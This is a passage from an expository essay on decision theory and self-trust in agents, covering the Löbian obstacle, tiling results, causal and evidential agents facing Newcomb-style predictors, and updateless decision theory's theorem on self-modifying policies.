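The 2013 paper offers partial repairs. One is an endless descending sequence of theories, each of which can prove the next one reliable, so the agent never runs out of theories. The mathematician Benja Fallenstein devised another, *parametric polymorphism*, which lets every generation use the same theory.

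That theory contains a symbol, κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. Its extra axioms say that if κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement is true of κ − 1. The parent tries to prove that nothing will go wrong for κ steps, rather than that nothing will ever go wrong. Because its successor acts on proofs of the same kind, the parent can conclude that the successor will be safe for κ − 1 steps, and the parent's own present step brings the total to κ. Parent and successor follow the same rule, so there is no level number that falls with each new successor.

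Because κ could be any whole number, someone outside the system who trusts ordinary arithmetic can conclude that the chain is safe for any number of steps. The agent itself proves only the weaker statement about κ. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say that such technical methods show that an agent can avoid the obstacle, but that they only partly address the underlying puzzles about what makes an agent coherent.

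A different approach restricts which successors the parent will consider. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* discusses a toy version in which a program X answers two kinds of question. Someone may offer X chocolate, which it should always accept. Someone may also show X the source code of another program, Y, and ask whether X accepts Y as its successor. X should accept many successors, but no chain of successors should lead to a program that refuses chocolate.

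One proposed version of X accepts Y if ordinary arithmetic proves that Y always says yes to chocolate and that Y accepts only successors X would accept. This X accepts itself, because it obviously accepts only the successors it accepts. If arithmetic proves only truths, every chain of successors is safe, because X would have approved each program in it directly. The drawback is that X must reject any successor that would accept even one program X would not, so its descendants can never become better at recognising safe successors.

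### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor's 2025 post, *Working through a small tiling result*, uses the same chocolate problem and comes closer to the original aim. Payor first considers a bot that accepts Y if T proves that Y is *good*. In effect, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors:

good(X): X takes the chocolate, and if X accepts Y, then good(Y)

This bot cannot accept itself, because it would first have to prove that every program it can prove good really is good. If it applied that result to a program that refuses chocolate, it would have a proof that T never proves one particular falsehood, and by Löb's theorem T would then be inconsistent.

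Payor's repair inserts one box into the definition:

good*(X): X takes the chocolate, and if X accepts Y, then □good*(Y)

A program now counts as good* if it takes the chocolate and T can *prove* that each successor it accepts is good*. The new bot accepts Y if T proves good*(Y). To accept itself, it has to show that whenever T proves good*(Y), T proves good*(Y), which is trivial. (The definition refers to itself, but only inside the box, so standard methods of self-reference in logic can construct it.)

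The bot no longer has to infer that a statement is true because T proves it. It shows only that every successor will come with a proof that it is good*. Someone who trusts T can infer more. If T proves that the first successor is good*, then that successor takes the chocolate, and T proves that whatever it accepts next is good*. The same reasoning applies to each later program. The safety of the chain therefore still depends on T being sound, which the bot never establishes.

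The new bot accepts Payor's first bot and every successor that the first bot would have accepted. It rejects a bot that accepts Y after finding only a proof that good*(Y) is provable. To accept that bot, T would have to derive □good*(Y) from □□good*(Y), which is another case of trusting its own proofs.

Payor calls the construction brittle. It works because the extra box comes just before another search for proofs, and a better theory would produce this adjustment without anyone designing it by hand. Payor credits the idea to Giles, a LessWrong user who suggested it 13 years earlier. Still, Payor suspects that the construction reflects a broader principle, which is that an agent can avoid the obstacle by showing that it will find *some* proof to justify whatever it does later, instead of trying to justify all its later proofs in advance with a proof of fixed length.

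### Probabilities in place of proofs

One commenter on Payor's post asked whether it would help to accept a small chance of failure in each generation. If the chance is 1% in the first generation and halves in each later one, the total chance of failure never exceeds 2%. Payor agreed that a guarantee of this kind might suit a realistic system, but asked why anyone should trust the probabilities where safety is concerned.

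Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The argument replaces "T proves φ" with "the system gives φ a probability of at least some threshold", such as 0.9. The proof of Löb's theorem needs the system to confirm its own conclusions, as in steps 2 and 6 above, but a system that is uncertain about its own probabilities can do this only approximately. If it gives a sentence a probability of at least 0.9, it may be nearly sure only that it gives the sentence at least 0.899. This gap can be arbitrarily small but never zero, and it prevents the last steps of the proof from connecting to the first.

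A counterexample shows that the theorem itself fails, not just this proof of it. Such a system gives 0 = 1 a probability close to zero, and it can prove that this probability is below 0.9. It can therefore prove "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1", since a false condition implies anything. If a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem held, the system would then have to prove that 0 = 1. It doesn't, since it can prove that 0 ≠ 1.

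This removes an obstacle but doesn't show that any agent will trust its successors, and Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong gave no positive tiling result. Paul Christiano had worked out a theory of probabilities that can refer to themselves in this way. When Yudkowsky presented it in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), he wrote that the Löbian obstacle remained unresolved. Resolving it would take a version of the theory that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

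*Logical inductors* met the first of these needs. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted, and improves them as it computes. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market where programs bet on the statements, and sets them so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

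Researchers have proved a restricted tiling theorem for an agent built on a logical inductor. At each step the agent picks one of two actions, 0 or 1, whichever has the higher expected utility by its current prices. It could also hand its next few choices to another program, B. The theorem says that, in the long run, the agent comes to expect no gain from doing so. (The possible gain is measured relative to how much those choices can still affect its utility, since otherwise it would shrink towards zero anyway.)

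The theorem has several limits:

- It covers only programs whose choices the agent can compute efficiently in advance. If B's choices depend on what the agent's own prices will be, or on a complicated environment, the proof fails. This rules out just the kind of successor that the Vingean principle is about.
- It covers a fixed number of steps. The proof assumes that the agent would judge its next action accurately after any recent sequence of actions, including ones it would never have chosen. For 10 steps that means 1,024 sequences, and the number doubles with each extra step.
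- The agent has to remember its past actions. If its later self will have forgotten when B took over, that later self's opinion is no longer a reliable guide for the present.
- Utility depends only on the sequence of actions, so the environment can't respond to a prediction of what the agent will choose.

The assumption about judging unusual situations is especially doubtful for self-modification, because an agent that never rewrites itself gets no feedback on what rewriting would do. The swimmer who stayed on the island had the same problem. Trust also has to be very high at each step to remain high over many steps. If an agent is 99% sure of making each choice well, and the choices are independent, it is only about 37% sure of making 100 in a row well.

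Demski once worked on the proof-based approach but has lost interest in it. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and can avoid the obstacle with methods that look less suspicious. He also thinks agents are better described as maximising expected utility than as proving a safety condition before every action. He would rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties and will keep them under reasonable assumptions, then check what happens when those assumptions are slightly wrong. The theorems he and his colleagues prove in *Understanding Trust* are therefore about agents that maximise expected utility. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to help explain how separate agents can cooperate, though he hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with a related result, Payor's lemma.

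## A causal decision theorist facing a predictor

The agent in this section knows exactly what each change to itself would do, unlike the previous section's agent, which couldn't prove enough about its successors to trust them. This agent wants to change because someone predicts its choices. It follows causal decision theory, so it judges an action only by what the action causes.

### Newcomb's problem

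The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor that is right 99% of the time puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing, and otherwise leaves the box empty.

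Causal and evidential decision theory differ in the probability they use for s, the contents of the opaque box, when they evaluate an action a:

Causal: EU(a) = Σ P(s) · u(s, a)

Evidential: EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(s, a)

The agent's choice can't affect what is already in the box, so a causal agent uses the same P(s) for both actions. If it thinks the million is there with probability q, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is $1,000 better whatever q is, so the agent takes both boxes. The predictor has usually foreseen this, so the agent usually leaves with $1,000.

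An evidential agent treats its choice as evidence about the prediction. It assigns a probability of 0.99 to getting the million if it one-boxes and 0.01 if it two-boxes, so it values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000.

The evidential rule does worse in another example, discussed in a 2015 paper by Everitt and colleagues. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but infected agents are more likely to do it. The evidential agent refuses because petting would be evidence of infection, while the causal agent pets the kitten. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, with 31.4% favouring two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing in a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite.

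### Changing before the prediction

Suppose the causal agent hears about the game a day before the predictor examines the agent, and can rewrite its own decision procedure. The rewrite affects what the predictor finds, and therefore what goes into the box.

| What the predictor examines | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| A one-boxer | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| A two-boxer | 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 |

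The agent would pay up to $979,000 to become a one-boxer, so causal decision theory is not reflectively consistent here. The hyperbolic planner wanted to restrain a later self with different priorities, but this agent and its later self both want as much money as possible. The problem is that the later self acts too late to influence the prediction.

A contract could also commit the agent to one-boxing. In a version by Everitt and colleagues, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing. Taking the second box would then lose it $1,000 overall, so a causal agent that has signed will take only one. With a 99% accurate predictor, signing before the prediction has an expected payoff of $990,000 − $300,000 = $690,000, against $11,000 for not signing. An evidential agent doesn't buy the contract, because it will one-box anyway.

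### The successor a causal agent would choose

A causal agent that could turn itself into anything would not become an evidential agent. Suppose a predictor copies the agent's code on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and the predictor uses the Monday copy to fill the boxes on Wednesday. Nothing the agent does on Tuesday can alter the copy. So for this game, the agent values a two-boxing successor at $1,000 more than a one-boxing successor, for the same reason that it two-boxes itself.

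The best successor by causal standards one-boxes if the prediction depends on an examination made after the rewrite, and otherwise two-boxes. The online encyclopedia Arbital calls this successor "Son of CDT" (CDT is causal decision theory). The entry, *Son of CDT*, says the successor treats the moment of its creation as having "magical significance".

The predictor may be able to work out from the Monday copy what the agent will become and what its successor will do. If so, it will usually leave the box empty, and the successor can expect $11,000. An agent that one-boxed in this game too could expect $990,000. The causal agent can see this on Tuesday, but it still won't build a successor that one-boxes here, because it regards the prediction as beyond its control.

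The successor also differs from an evidential agent when both boxes are transparent, a variant that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced. An evidential agent that can see the million learns nothing more about it from its choice, so it takes both boxes. But an agent that would one-box whatever it saw would usually find the million there, so a causal agent would choose to become that kind of agent before the prediction.

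| Problem | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, predictor examines the agent after the rewrite | two-boxes | one-boxes | one-boxes |
| Opaque box, predictor examined the agent before the rewrite | two-boxes | one-boxes | two-boxes |
| Transparent boxes, predictor examines the agent after the rewrite | two-boxes | two-boxes | one-boxes |
| The kitten | pets it | leaves it | pets it |

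The transparent boxes also give an evidential agent a reason to change itself in advance, so evidential decision theory is not reflectively consistent either.

### Rational irrationality

Yudkowsky argued in 2010 that the causal agent's wish to change is a defect in its theory. The predictor considers only which boxes the agent will take, so an agent that wants the million could take one box without first rewriting itself. The LessWrong post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* predicts that any sufficiently powerful intelligence built on causal decision theory would soon modify itself to stop using the theory.

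Defenders of causal theory reply that the predictor gives some agents better options than it gives others. Schwarz writes in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* that evidential agents choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while causal agents choose between nothing and $1,000. Causal agents therefore do as well as their options allow. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a rival theory, Schwarz accepts that almost everyone who one-boxes ends up with $1,000,000 but still calls one-boxing irrational.

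On this view, it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Derek Parfit gave an example in 1984, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, so threats no longer work on him. It was rational to take the drug, even though he acts irrationally under its influence. A defender of causal decision theory can describe the one-boxer in the same way.

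David Gauthier held that if it is rational to give yourself a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit objected that you might benefit from becoming someone who always carries out threats, even a threat to blow up both parties. If the other person ignored the threat, setting off the bomb would only do harm, which is hard to call rational. Gauthier later narrowed his claim to say that carrying out a plan is rational only if the agent expects to do better than if it had never adopted the plan. Carrying out the failed threat doesn't meet this condition, but one-boxing seems to, because the agent standing before the boxes still expects $990,000, compared with $11,000 if it had never changed.

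Both sides agree on what the agent should do before the prediction and how much it will gain. They disagree about whether to judge an act by its own effects or by the effects of being disposed to perform it. If only the act's own effects matter, a theory can be correct even though its followers would pay to abandon it. But this defence is weaker for the successor's behaviour towards the Monday copy, where causal theory itself recommends staying a two-boxer and the agent ends up poor.

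### Whether the inability to bind oneself is an excuse

Another defence is that the agent's situation is at fault, not its decision theory. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued that rational agents can be exploited in some cases because they can't bind themselves to a future course of action. Meacham generalises this in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) into a *Binding Principle*: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

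In an example that involves no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, and each piece is worth its fraction of that. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. No single piece makes the difference between finitely many and infinitely many, so she accepts every one and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would end with almost 1.

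Binding here means having an extra option that leads directly to the result of following a plan. Meacham distinguishes it from willpower, the ability to carry out whatever one plans. Willpower wouldn't help Eve as long as she followed standard decision theory, because sticking to a limit would mean refusing a piece that she should take under that theory.

The Binding Principle helps evidential theory more than causal theory. Meacham shows this with a ten-game baseball series in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An evidential agent prefers the Red Sox bet whichever forecast it hears, because that bet wins more if it wins and loses less if it loses. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and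 expects to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the forecasts, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7.

If the evidential agent could bind itself before hearing any forecasts, it would bet on the Yankees and do just as well. But if Newcomb's predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, a causal agent could not influence the prediction by binding itself, so it would still two-box and get $1,000. The principle therefore excuses the evidential agent's losses but not the causal agent's.

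Meacham rejects the principle anyway. An agent that can bind itself faces a different decision problem, and doing well there doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. The defence would work if every decision rule led agents like Eve to disaster, but some don't. Meacham's example is *cohesive decision theory*, which scores a complete strategy S, one that specifies an act for every decision problem, by

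CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

where w runs over possible worlds, and ic and iu are the agent's initial beliefs and utilities. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation, as though it had bound itself at the start. (The next section's updateless agent is a close relative.)

Meacham admits that the rule has odd results of its own. Under it, an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar should go there even though she expects to start drinking, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and the rule scores each strategy as if she will follow it. The ignorant agent made a similar mistake about its own later actions.

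### Deciding before the prediction

Some philosophers think a causal agent can one-box without rewriting itself or binding itself by contract. Wolfgang Spohn, who defended two-boxing for decades before changing his mind, argues in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) that the usual analysis overlooks the agent's decision, which is a separate event from the act and may happen much earlier.

Spohn begins with Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. You know now that by noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't form the intention.

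Spohn replies that you can decide before midnight and refuse to reconsider. The decision then causes both the scanner reading and the drinking, and as a package these are worth having. He gives Newcomb's problem the same structure:

decision → prediction → contents of the opaque box

decision → taking one box or both

The decision affects the prediction, though the act still does not, so ordinary causal reasoning favours one-boxing if the agent chooses between decisions. Spohn does not accept evidential reasoning in general. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, a person with the desire may as well smoke. But if the desire caused the cancer, it would be better not to have the desire.

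In the usual story, the agent first hears about the game when it is already standing before the boxes, so its decision seems to come too late. Spohn admits that this is a weak point in his argument. He suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people already have an answer to whether polar bears live in Africa even if they have never considered the question.

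In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz agrees that an agent with advance notice should bind itself if it can. But he says its later self would then be blindly executing a plan, and so would not be *deciding* to one-box. Spohn might call this carrying out an earlier decision, so the two may disagree here mainly about words.

They differ more over whether people should become one-boxers in case they ever meet such a predictor. Schwarz describes a game, Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only if it thinks the agent would *two-box* in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge game, but committed one-boxers will usually find only $1,000.

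If the demon is also 99% accurate, being a one-boxer gains $979,000 in the original game and loses $980,000 in the Revenge game. An agent that expects to play one of them once should therefore expect becoming a one-boxer to pay only if it thinks the original game is at least slightly more likely. A commenter replied that people often reward others for being trustworthy and rarely punish them for it, so the original game is a better model of ordinary life. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and about one another, so many everyday cases like these may not be Newcomb problems.

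### What a sequential agent learns from its own plans

Spohn's solution requires a decision that the agent can treat as a cause, but the formal model of Everitt and colleagues doesn't represent decisions separately. It contains a hidden state, such as the contents of the opaque box, and the agent's actions and percepts. A causal agent evaluates an action by *intervening* on it, which means setting the action while ignoring whatever would normally cause it. An action set this way provides no evidence about the hidden state.

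The agent in this model makes a series of choices, so it must also consider what its later choices reveal. Write h for the history so far, a for the next action, e for the next percept and π for the agent's policy after that action. The agent could predict e in any of these ways:

- *Action-evidential*: P(e | h, a). The agent treats only its next action as evidence.
- *Policy-evidential*: P(e | h, a, π). It also treats its later policy as evidence.
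- *Causal*: P(e | h, do(a)). The "do" marks an intervention.

A fourth version would also intervene on the later policy, but Everitt and colleagues prove that this gives the same predictions as the causal rule. An intervention on a later action can't affect an earlier percept and gives no evidence about the hidden state, so only evidential theory extends in two ways.

To show how the evidential versions differ, they add a doctor to the kitten problem, who can test for the parasite and safely remove it. Suppose treatment lowers the agent's utility by 4 units and illness lowers it by 10, and the agent thinks it has a 50% chance of being infected. It is unlikely to meet a kitten, but it knows it would leave one alone. A policy-evidential agent treats this from the start as evidence that it isn't infected. If that lowers its estimate to 20%, it expects to lose only 2 units by skipping the doctor,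 so it doesn't go. An action-evidential agent updates only if it meets a kitten. It expects to lose nearly 5 units by not going, so it chooses treatment.

Everitt and colleagues calculate each agent's policy by reasoning about what it will do after every history, so all three agents foresee their later choices, unlike the naive planner. A causal agent still can't make the million more likely just by planning to one-box, because the plan consists only of interventions made after the prediction. But signing a contract or rewriting its code before the prediction can influence what is predicted, so a causal agent wants to modify itself even with perfect foresight.

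Evidential agents have a different problem when they can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Both kinds avoid looking, even when it is free, because they know they would two-box whatever they saw. The causal agent doesn't mind looking, since it will two-box anyway.

An agent that learns by trial and error may also end up two-boxing. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies agents that estimate the value of each action from experience. The predictor responds to p, the probability with which the agent's policy one-boxes. On average, one-boxing earns 10p and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. An agent that always one-boxes therefore earns 10, and one that always two-boxes earns 5, but at any given p two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent keeps exploring, comes to value actions accurately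 and settles on a policy, that policy must be to two-box.

The Bellman argument for a fixed policy fails here because it assumes the environment responds only to actions. When the environment also responds to the policy, replacing an action with one that looks better can change the rewards for every action. The optimal policy in this game is to always one-box, even though one-boxing has the lower value at every turn.

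### Plans that a causal agent can choose but not carry out

Being able to commit in advance doesn't always help a causal agent. Schwarz's earlier post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a case that the philosopher Arif Ahmed devised to show that causal agents can knowingly make a series of choices that leaves them worse off than an available alternative. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz adds a coin to Ahmed's case to test his own version of dynamic consistency, the principle that a rational agent can carry out any plan it could rationally choose.

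The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. The agent can one-box, two-box or let a fair coin decide. The predictor foresees this choice, but not how the coin will land. Before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction matched the number of boxes taken. Betting on a match wins $25 or loses $75, and betting against one wins $75 or loses $25.

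| Plan | Payoff if the box holds $100 | Payoff if the box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet on a match | $125 | −$75 |
| One-box, bet against | $75 | $75 |
| Two-box, bet on a match | $25 | $25 |
| Two-box, bet against | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet on a match | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
| Toss the coin, bet against | $125 on average | $25 on average |

If the agent must choose a whole plan at once, it can rationally choose only a plan that still looks best once it knows its choice. "One-box, bet on a match" fails this test. If the agent chose it, the box would hold $100, and "two-box, bet against" would then pay $175 instead of $125. The only plan that passes is to toss the coin and bet against a match. The box is then equally likely to be full or empty, so the plan is worth $75, and no other plan is worth more.

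If the agent instead makes the choices one at a time, it can do better. It knows that once it has picked a number of boxes, it will bet on a match, so it can expect $125 if it one-boxes. Two-boxing would also be stable, but would pay only $25. On the version of causal decision theory that picks the best stable option, the agent one-boxes and then bets on a match. It can't rationally carry out the plan it would have chosen if it had made both choices at once.

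Schwarz says that an agent able to fix both choices at the start shouldn't do so. An agent that controls both choices at once can't rationally intend to one-box, so the predictor gives it a worse set of options on average.

A more permissive version of causal decision theory allows any stable option, not just the best one. The agent may then carry out the coin plan, or one-box and get $125. Schwarz proves that this version satisfies the principle except in some odd cases where the agent doesn't know which of several equally good options it would later take.

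The philosopher Dmitri Gallow offered a harder case in the comments. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and can then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle (A for B, B for C, or C for A). The predictor has put nothing in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a $100 debt in the one after that.

Planning to pick A and then swap it for B makes no sense, because picking B at the start gives the same box and saves $60. Suppose, though, that the agent has already picked A and thinks it will keep it with probability x. Keeping A is worth 100x − 100 dollars, and swapping is worth 100x − 60. Swapping is $40 better whatever x is, so a causal agent always swaps and pays $60 for a box the predictor has left empty. Before picking, it would pay almost $60 for a lock that stopped it from swapping, even though the prediction has already been made.

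Schwarz replied that no first choice is stable here, so a rational agent would have to stay undecided or pick at random. If it then learned which box it had picked, it would gain relevant new information, and his principle doesn't cover cases where that happens. He still found the case worrying.

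## An updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once

The causal agent in the previous section wanted to change itself before a predictor examined it. An agent can also want to change itself before it learns something that will make it abandon a plan it now favors. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this motive because an updateless agent picks the response it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. Demski and colleagues prove that one version, UDT 1.1, never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if the environment is fair in a sense they define.

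### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), and Demski and colleagues use it with smaller sums. Omega, an honest being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega pays the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
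|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$10 | $100 | $45 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Once the agent has seen heads, paying costs $10 and brings nothing. Causal and evidential agents both update on the result of the toss, so they refuse. Before the toss, though, they would prefer to be agents that pay. If they can modify themselves then, a patch that forces them to pay is worth $45 to them, and they should give up any smaller amount to get it.

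The hyperbolic planner also disagreed with its later self, but that was because of its discounting. Here the agent values money equally at both times, and only its information has changed. Schwarz's version of dynamic consistency doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the agent learns nothing relevant between choices. Gauthier's narrowed rule would not support paying, because after heads, an agent that carries out the plan is $10 worse off than if it had never adopted it.

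In Nesov's version, Omega asks for $100 and might have paid $10,000, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. An agent with advance notice could sign a contract that costs it $1,000 if it refuses to pay. But Nesov stipulates that the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, when it is too late to sign a contract or patch itself.

An updateless agent pays anyway. It still judges its policy by the probabilities it started with, so it gives the tails outcome a weight of one half. It gains nothing from a patch that forces it to pay, since it would pay without one.

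UDT 1.1 chooses the policy

π* = argmax over π of E_p(u | π* = π)

where p is the agent's *prior*, its beliefs before any observation, and u is utility. On the right-hand side, π* is the agent's own name for its policy, so the condition means "my policy turns out to be π". The agent treats its policy as evidence about everything that might depend on it, including Omega's prediction.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* writes the mugging as a short computer program. After heads, the program runs the agent's code to see whether it pays. After tails, it uses Omega's prediction of what the same code would do after heads. The agent's choice of output therefore affects what happens after both heads and tails. The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. If it is right with probability r, paying is worth an average of 50r − 5 dollars and refusing is worth 50 − 50r, so the agent should pay if r is above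 0.55.

Many people find it absurd to pay. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* compared it to a lottery with two tickets left at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would feel they owed Bob the $100. Others replied that you have a continuing friendship with Bob, and that nothing in the story makes him give you a winning ticket only if you would have paid for a losing one. The case for self-modification doesn't depend on who is right about paying, because the updating agent itself values the patch at $45 before the toss.

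### Self-modifying actions and their harmless twins

To prove something about self-modification in general, Demski and colleagues treat a policy as a table with one entry for each observation. Each observation has its own set of available actions, some of which are self-modifying. For every self-modifying action a, the model includes:

- a harmless twin, â, which looks the same from outside but leaves the agent as it was
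- a list, mod(a), of the policy entries that a overwrites and what it puts there

The list can't depend on what the policy already contains. For example, an action can force the agent to "pay when asked", but not to "do the opposite of what I would have done".

The model then removes self-modifying actions one at a time. It eliminates an action a from a policy by replacing it with â and writing the entries from mod(a) into the table, leaving everything else unchanged. Repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain gives the effective policy, eff(π).

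Suppose an agent passes a maintenance port on Monday and again on Tuesday, and on Wednesday Omega may ask it for $10. Patch A, available on Monday, makes the agent load patch B on Tuesday, and patch B makes it pay on Wednesday.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday, if asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | load A | load nothing | refuse |
| After eliminating A | pretend to load A | load B | refuse |
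| After eliminating B | pretend to load A | pretend to load B | pay |

The last row is the effective policy. An onlooker couldn't tell an agent with this policy from one with the original policy. Each agent seems to load two patches and then pays, although the original table lists "refuse".

Some combinations of edits have no well-defined result. If patch B instead made the agent load A on Monday, eliminating A would put B into Tuesday's entry, eliminating B would put A back into Monday's, and the process would never end. When edits conflict, the result can depend on the order in which they are eliminated. Suppose Monday's patch forces the agent to pay on Wednesday and Tuesday's forces it to refuse. Eliminating Monday's patch first gives "refuse", but eliminating Tuesday's first gives "pay".

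In real life, the order of events would settle both cases. A patch loaded on Tuesday can't change what happened on Monday, but it overwrites Monday's patch. The model has no notion of time, because Demski and colleagues wanted to stay close to the spirit of UDT, which avoids relying on time and causation. Instead, they require every decision problem to offer only actions that lead to exactly one effective policy. They admit that this indirectly brings back a notion of time, and they aren't convinced it is the best solution.

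The model also assumes that modifications always work. If patch B worked only 90% of the time, the agent would pay on 90% of Wednesdays, and a table with one action per entry could not describe that behaviour.

This assumption matters because an unreliable patch can be useful. Suppose a predictor that knows the agent's policy hides $10 in whichever of two drawers the agent won't open. A policy that always leads to the same drawer earns nothing. A patch with a 50% chance of switching the agent's choice, in a way the predictor can't foresee, would earn $5 on average. An agent with no other source of randomness would strictly prefer to load the patch.

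### Why no self-modifying policy does better

The theorem needs one more assumption, which Demski and colleagues call *policy fairness*:

If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then E_p(u | π* = π₁) = E_p(u | π* = π₂).

Two policies that produce the same outward behaviour must have the same expected utility, regardless of how the agent modifies itself internally. This requirement makes the fairness assumption from the first section precise, and it plays the same role as modification-independence in the model of Everitt and colleagues.

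Theorem 1 of *Understanding Trust* states that, under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. The proof is short:

1. Take any self-modifying policy, π_m. Its effective policy, eff(π_m), contains no self-modifying actions.
2. Elimination therefore has nothing left to remove from eff(π_m), so eff(eff(π_m)) = eff(π_m).
3. This means that π_m and eff(π_m) have the same effective policy, and by policy fairness they have the same expected utility.
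4. So for every self-modifying policy, there is one without self-modification that is just as good.

In the mugging, suppose that using the port costs $2. Loading a patch and then paying Omega is worth $43, and so is pretending to load it and then paying. The agent ignores the port and pays, because that is worth $45.

Policy fairness alone doesn't remove the incentive to self-modify. The agent that updates on the coin faces the same fair problem and still wants the patch. It can't realistically pretend to load the patch and then pay, because it will refuse to pay when the time comes. UDT 1.1 can count on paying because it chooses its response to heads as part of the whole policy and never reconsiders it with different probabilities.

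The theorem allows ties, so the agent might load a patch if doing so carries no penalty. Unlike the ignorant agent, UDT 1.1 accounts for all of a patch's effects, so if it adopts a self-modifying policy, the resulting behaviour is as good as any other, judged by its prior.

### One choice and no trust

Demski and colleagues say their result is "not very satisfying". A tiling theorem should show why an agent at one moment trusts itself at another, but UDT 1.1 makes only one real choice.

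*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) states UDT 1.1 formally. Before receiving any input, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and finds the best one, f*. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X). If it has stored f*, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again. The later agent only looks up an answer, so the earlier agent doesn't need to trust its judgement. A single maximisation at the start also settled everything for Orseau and Ring's space-time-embedded agent.

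According to Demski and colleagues, repeating the calculation at every step would not help, because the agent would get the same table again and would still not be reasoning about its other decisions in any significant way.

No powerful agent could choose its whole policy at once in practice. With two actions for each observation, 10 possible observations allow 1,024 policies, and 100 allow about 10³⁰. A realistic agent does some of its thinking only once it is in a situation, so it can't know in advance everything it will decide. Theorem 1 assumes the agent doesn't have this problem, so it falls short of the Vingean principle.

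### An offer to pay for different tastes

Policy fairness fails whenever someone rewards the agent for its internal state. Suppose a relative offers to buy the agent a $20 lunch if it rewrites itself to find meat disgusting, and she can tell whether it has done so. The agent values the meat it would give up at $15.

| Policy | Lunch | Meat given up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline and keep eating meat | $0 | $0 | $0 |
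| Change tastes | $20 | −$15 | $5 |
| Pretend to change, then avoid meat | $0 | −$15 | −$15 |

The last two policies involve the same outward behaviour, but one is worth $20 more, so UDT 1.1 strictly prefers to change its tastes. Its reasoning is sound, and the theorem doesn't apply here.

If the relative cared only about what the agent ate, the problem would be fair. The agent could order vegetables and get the free lunch without changing its tastes. Omega is fair in this sense, even though it seems to look inside the agent, because the payment depends only on what the agent would do.

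Counting whatever the relative can detect as outward behaviour might save policy fairness. But the model also assumes that every self-modifying action has a twin that no observer can distinguish from it, and that assumption fails if she can always tell the difference.

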